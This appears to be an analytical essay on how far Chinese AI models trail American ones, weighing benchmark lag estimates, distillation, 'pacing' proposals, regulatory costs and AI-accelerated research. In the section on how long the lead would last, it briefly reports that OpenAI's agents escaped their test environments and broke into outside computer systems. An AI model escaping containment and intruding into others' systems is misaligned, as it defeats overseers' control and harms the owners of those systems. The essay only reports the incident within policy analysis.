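Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level overall with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and level in cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The lag was therefore about six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. The overall lag is not strictly comparable with V4 Pro's eight months, because the table of results for GLM-5.2 has no test of abstract reasoning.

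Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and measured the lag from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months.

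The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures only how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, but the open models it tested in 2026 were Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer long tests and trusted them less.

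AISI thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had not tuned its set-up to maximise their performance. It also warned that the shorter lag didn't show whether open models would match the jumps that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview had made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3: from six weeks to eleven months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months. Only two models ranked higher on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were 37 and seven days old respectively. Calculations by scaling01 gave very different lags for this one model.

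| Scale and rule | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Estimated ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Estimated ECI, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Looking forward to Mythos Preview, trends of Moonshot and Z.ai | 8.6 to 8.8 months |
| Looking forward to Mythos Preview, trend of all leading Chinese models | 11 months |

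The choice of benchmarks accounts for much of the spread. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 did well on both. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks on Moonshot's own list, which contained no advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark that counts towards the ECI, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

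At first, scaling01 estimated K3's ECI at 158.3, based on its Artificial Analysis score. Using actual results, including FrontierMath, lowered the estimate to 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models were gaining about 14 points a year, so this 2.8-point correction adds more than two months to the estimated lag.

The rule used to measure the lag also affects the result. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so a comparison with the nearest American model depends partly on luck. Trend lines smooth this out, but they also hide sudden changes. If K3 was a real leap for China, an estimate of six months is too long. The direction of the trend even differs between the two scales. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

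The longest figures in the table are forecasts. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The model did not affect K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 was not close to it. A large American advance lengthens the forward-looking lag at once and the backward-looking lag only later, as Chinese models take longer to match it.

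If past trends continue, Chinese models will reach 161 between late December 2026 and March 2027. The wait in the table starts in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If it started at K3's release, it would be five to eight months.

As with R1, unreleased American models can make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In July, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back still better models. Outsiders rarely know when a company in either country first used a model internally.

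CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested K3, but only on cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American models, but did not convert the gap into months.

### Why a gap of 3% says little about time

Some widely quoted figures are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

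Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in March. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure averaged 10% to 15% over the year to June, so the two groups can't have been measuring the same thing.

Such numbers mislead because, under CAISI's formula, the same difference in ability produces a large percentage gap on some tasks and a small one on others. Suppose two models are 460 points apart, like GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. On tasks that the weaker model solves half the time, the stronger one should solve 93%, a gap of 43 percentage points. On tasks that the weaker one solves 97% of the time, the stronger one should solve 99.8%, a gap of less than three percentage points. If both countries' models improve equally while the test stays the same, the percentage gap will shrink towards zero as they approach full marks, even if the lag in months never changes.

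### The latest figures

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI measured a shorter lag of four months for GLM-5.2 on short tasks. The difference doesn't show that the lag had grown, because Epoch counted back from October and AISI from GLM-5.2's release.

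Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led the general ECI with 169, but Mantell and Stewart did not report how many months Chinese models lagged on it. The closest substitute is an older figure from Epoch AI, which calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its earlier count. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure is a fair guide to China's position in early 2026, but not after the American releases of the autumn.

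Other recent estimates have no published method. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily in October that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. His first figure agrees with the 2023 article, but Chinese models matched GPT-4 on Epoch's scores after 14 months, well before R1. Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the training of models on a stronger model's outputs.

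## Does a lag of some months mean that the United States must hurry?

In November 2026 two writers used nearly the same lag to argue for opposite policies. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang, who writes about China, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that Americans must settle their fears about AI and pull ahead. Eighteen days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model.

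A lead in months supports neither policy by itself. Each of the common arguments needs further premises, which its supporters often leave unstated.

| American lead | Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Do not regulate | Rules would cost American companies months, and a lead of months decides something important |
| Long | There is room to regulate | The lead will last, and rules will use up only a little of it |
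| Short | Protect it with chip controls | A lack of chips holds China back, and the controls work |
| Short or long | Spend it on safety | China cannot copy or steal the lead, and the time gained is enough to make AI safer |

Wang makes the first argument, and Toner, Xiao and Ding made the second in 2023. Amodei made the third in January 2025 and now combines it with the fourth. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's answer to the worry about China as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backed three bills in Congress to tighten chip controls.

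### How long would the lead last?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside computer systems. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then called for "pacing". *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defined pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while still putting AI to use.

Suppose that both countries' models now improve at the same pace and that the American lead is seven months, Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. Let u be the American pace after a slowdown and c the Chinese pace, each as a share of today's. The lead shrinks by c − u months every month, so if c is larger than u it runs out after

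7 / (c − u) months.

| American pace | Chinese pace | Time until parity | American delay by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Unchanged | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Unchanged | 14 months | 7 months |
| Full stop | Half | 14 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Never | No limit |

The last column compares American progress with what it would have been at full speed. A slowdown to half speed lasts 14 months, twice as long as a full stop, but gains no extra delay because American companies would still make seven months' progress in that time. The total delay grows only if China slows down too.

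A shorter lead gives the United States less time to pause or slow down. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. With that lead, American developers could stop for about three months, or work at half speed for about six, before Chinese developers caught up.

Some people think no lead of this size is enough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. For him, it hardly matters whether the lead is three months or 12. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an agreement.

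### How much of China's pace comes from American work?

The pace of Chinese progress is the least certain number in this calculation. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should instead ask "What would the US-China gap look like if we slowed down?" They divided Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. Sources of the second part include smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, staff who return from American companies, and training environments that Chinese labs buy from American suppliers.

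If Chinese progress is mostly home-grown, an American slowdown would hardly affect it. If it mostly derives from American work, it could slow down a lot, but not immediately, because existing American models would stay on sale during a stop and Chinese labs could keep distilling them until they caught up. To get the 14-month stop in the table, American companies would probably have to block the copying as well. tilmanr and Schaeffer singled out distillation because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to prevent.

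American security agencies think the lag matters a great deal. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "core" of Chinese companies' development strategy. It accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, partly through proxy services that evade restrictions on Chinese users.

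The agencies did not estimate how much any Chinese model had gained from distillation. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and could only have helped later versions. They also wrote that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 37 days after Fable 5's release, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

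In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese AI. Their review drew on the September advisory, so it is not independent confirmation.

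*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the findings of a Reuters examination of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. They warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation also can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

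Chinese officials at talks in Chengdu in July defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. The US official said Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

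Chinese labs keep up with far less computing power, so another possible explanation is that they use chips efficiently, as DeepSeek already did with V3. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

The American crackdown on distillation may help settle the dispute. If Washington is right, the lag should grow as access gets harder, and Ahmed has warned that it might. Raschka's figure of 93 days shows no such growth so far, but Chinese labs may still be using data they collected earlier. Nobody has published an estimate of how much China's progress would slow without American models to copy.

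### What if AI speeds up AI research?

A fixed lag in months becomes a larger difference in capability when progress speeds up. METR, an independent evaluator, published findings from an 11-week study of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on an internal index until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that. At those rates, seven months of progress has grown from about nine points to about 17.

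If Chinese labs had sped up as much as Anthropic, they would still cover those 17 points in seven months. If they were still gaining 15 points a year, they would need more than 13 months, and American labs could stop completely for that long before Chinese labs caught up.

Another measure is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, a model with a seven-month lead can complete tasks about three times as long as its rival can.

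METR's central estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is rough, since other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that Anthropic was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. It forecast that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. If this forecast is right, a seven-month lead could mean that one country has such a system and the other doesn't.

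The best argument for hurrying is that the first country to automate AI research might gain a permanent lead. But that country would also be the first to face the danger from the resulting systems. The forecasters who raise this possibility want a slowdown, because they don't think anyone will know how to make those systems safe in time.

Parrack argued that the United States could slow down because its main advantage is computing power. He put that advantage at about nine to one for the country, and at about 3.5 to one for a leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimated that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. A company that had used up its lead to work on safety could then match China's pace with a fraction of its chips, or use more of them to move ahead again.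 But Parrack acknowledged that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models or steal their parameters, because a Chinese lab could then gain from American research without spending as much.

### What would safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He considered laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. He estimated that testing would cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of what it might spend on training a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training spending. He allowed another 1% for later rules, such as outside audits.

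Alexander concluded that rules costing 2% would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. He equated the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time to the lead, those rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considered that he might be wrong by a factor of ten. By the same conversion, a rule that raised training costs by 10% would use up two to four weeks of the lead. Ten such rules would use up five to ten months, possibly the whole lead that Epoch AI measured. He thought chip exports mattered far more, because the sales then under discussion would have cut the American advantage in newly added computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

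Alexander's estimate covers modest rules for companies that train frontier models. He thought rules for ordinary users of AI could do more harm. Colorado's AI Act, for example, requires schools, hospitals and businesses to assess their systems for discrimination every year, which might discourage small organisations from using AI. He also pointed out that safety rules could protect the American lead, because SB 53 makes companies report how they secure their models against theft.

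The price of training is a poor way to estimate the effect of rules that make companies wait. Amodei proposed that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. A two-month delay would equal more than a quarter of a seven-month lead and two-thirds of a three-month lead.

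### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a small test of how much a developer loses by slowing down. Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race. He presented the announcement as the second part of a September essay that had called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

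Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, but Anthropic did not stop its other research. Lifland reported that his group had used a model to estimate the delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or about 1% of that lead, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have moved its computing power to later stages of training anyway.

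A delay at one company need not reduce the American lead, which depends on the best model from any American company. Amodei himself wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Better security could also prolong the lead by making Anthropic's models harder to steal. Haste can itself cause delays. Parrack noted that OpenAI had already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

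### Is the frontier the right thing to measure?

Some analysts think the lag between the best models is a poor measure of national power. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate intelligence committee that long-term growth depends heavily on how widely an economy adopts a technology, whoever invents it. He divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those for innovation and those for diffusion, or the spread of technology. China ranked close to the United States on innovation, averaging 13.8 against 11.9, but well behind on diffusion, averaging 47.2 against 26.9. Ding said claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

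Ding's figures predate ChatGPT, and more recent writers see adoption as China's strength. Alexander thought China was most likely to win in applications, especially in manufacturing and robots. *Are the US' AI models better than China's?* (Wu, 2026) argued that China was aiming for mass adoption with models that were cheap and good enough. The House committees found that American companies already use Chinese models widely. That brings Chinese developers customers and influence, but it also helps American companies adopt AI.

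Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the race has no single finish line. He expected the United States to keep its lead in the most advanced AI services while China spread cheaper models around the world and built AI into machines and factories. He thought this outcome more likely after President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. If Kahl is right, reaching the next frontier model sooner would do little to help the United States compete in robots or factories.

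Ding conceded in his testimony that military power may depend more on the frontier, but added that armed forces can also be slow to spread new systems through their ranks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asked how a marginal lead in frontier models would become military domination, and thought Amodei had asserted that it would more than shown it. Some military uses don't need a frontier model. Reuters found that Chinese military researchers were using the outputs of American models to train small, specialised ones that run on local computers, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026).

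Cybersecurity is different, because a better model may find weaknesses that a weaker one misses. The House committees warned that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in this field. They cited an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That gap was only slightly shorter than six months, and it gave the organisations with access to Mythos Preview time to fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable model.

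Having the most advanced model probably matters most in AI research. An economy can take decades to absorb a new technology, but an AI company can immediately use its newest model to help build the next one, so Ding's argument about slow adoption is weak there. If AI is speeding up research as much as METR's higher estimates suggest, even a short lead could grow quickly. A lead of a few months is likely to stay that size if the speedup is close to METR's lowest estimate, 1.1-fold.
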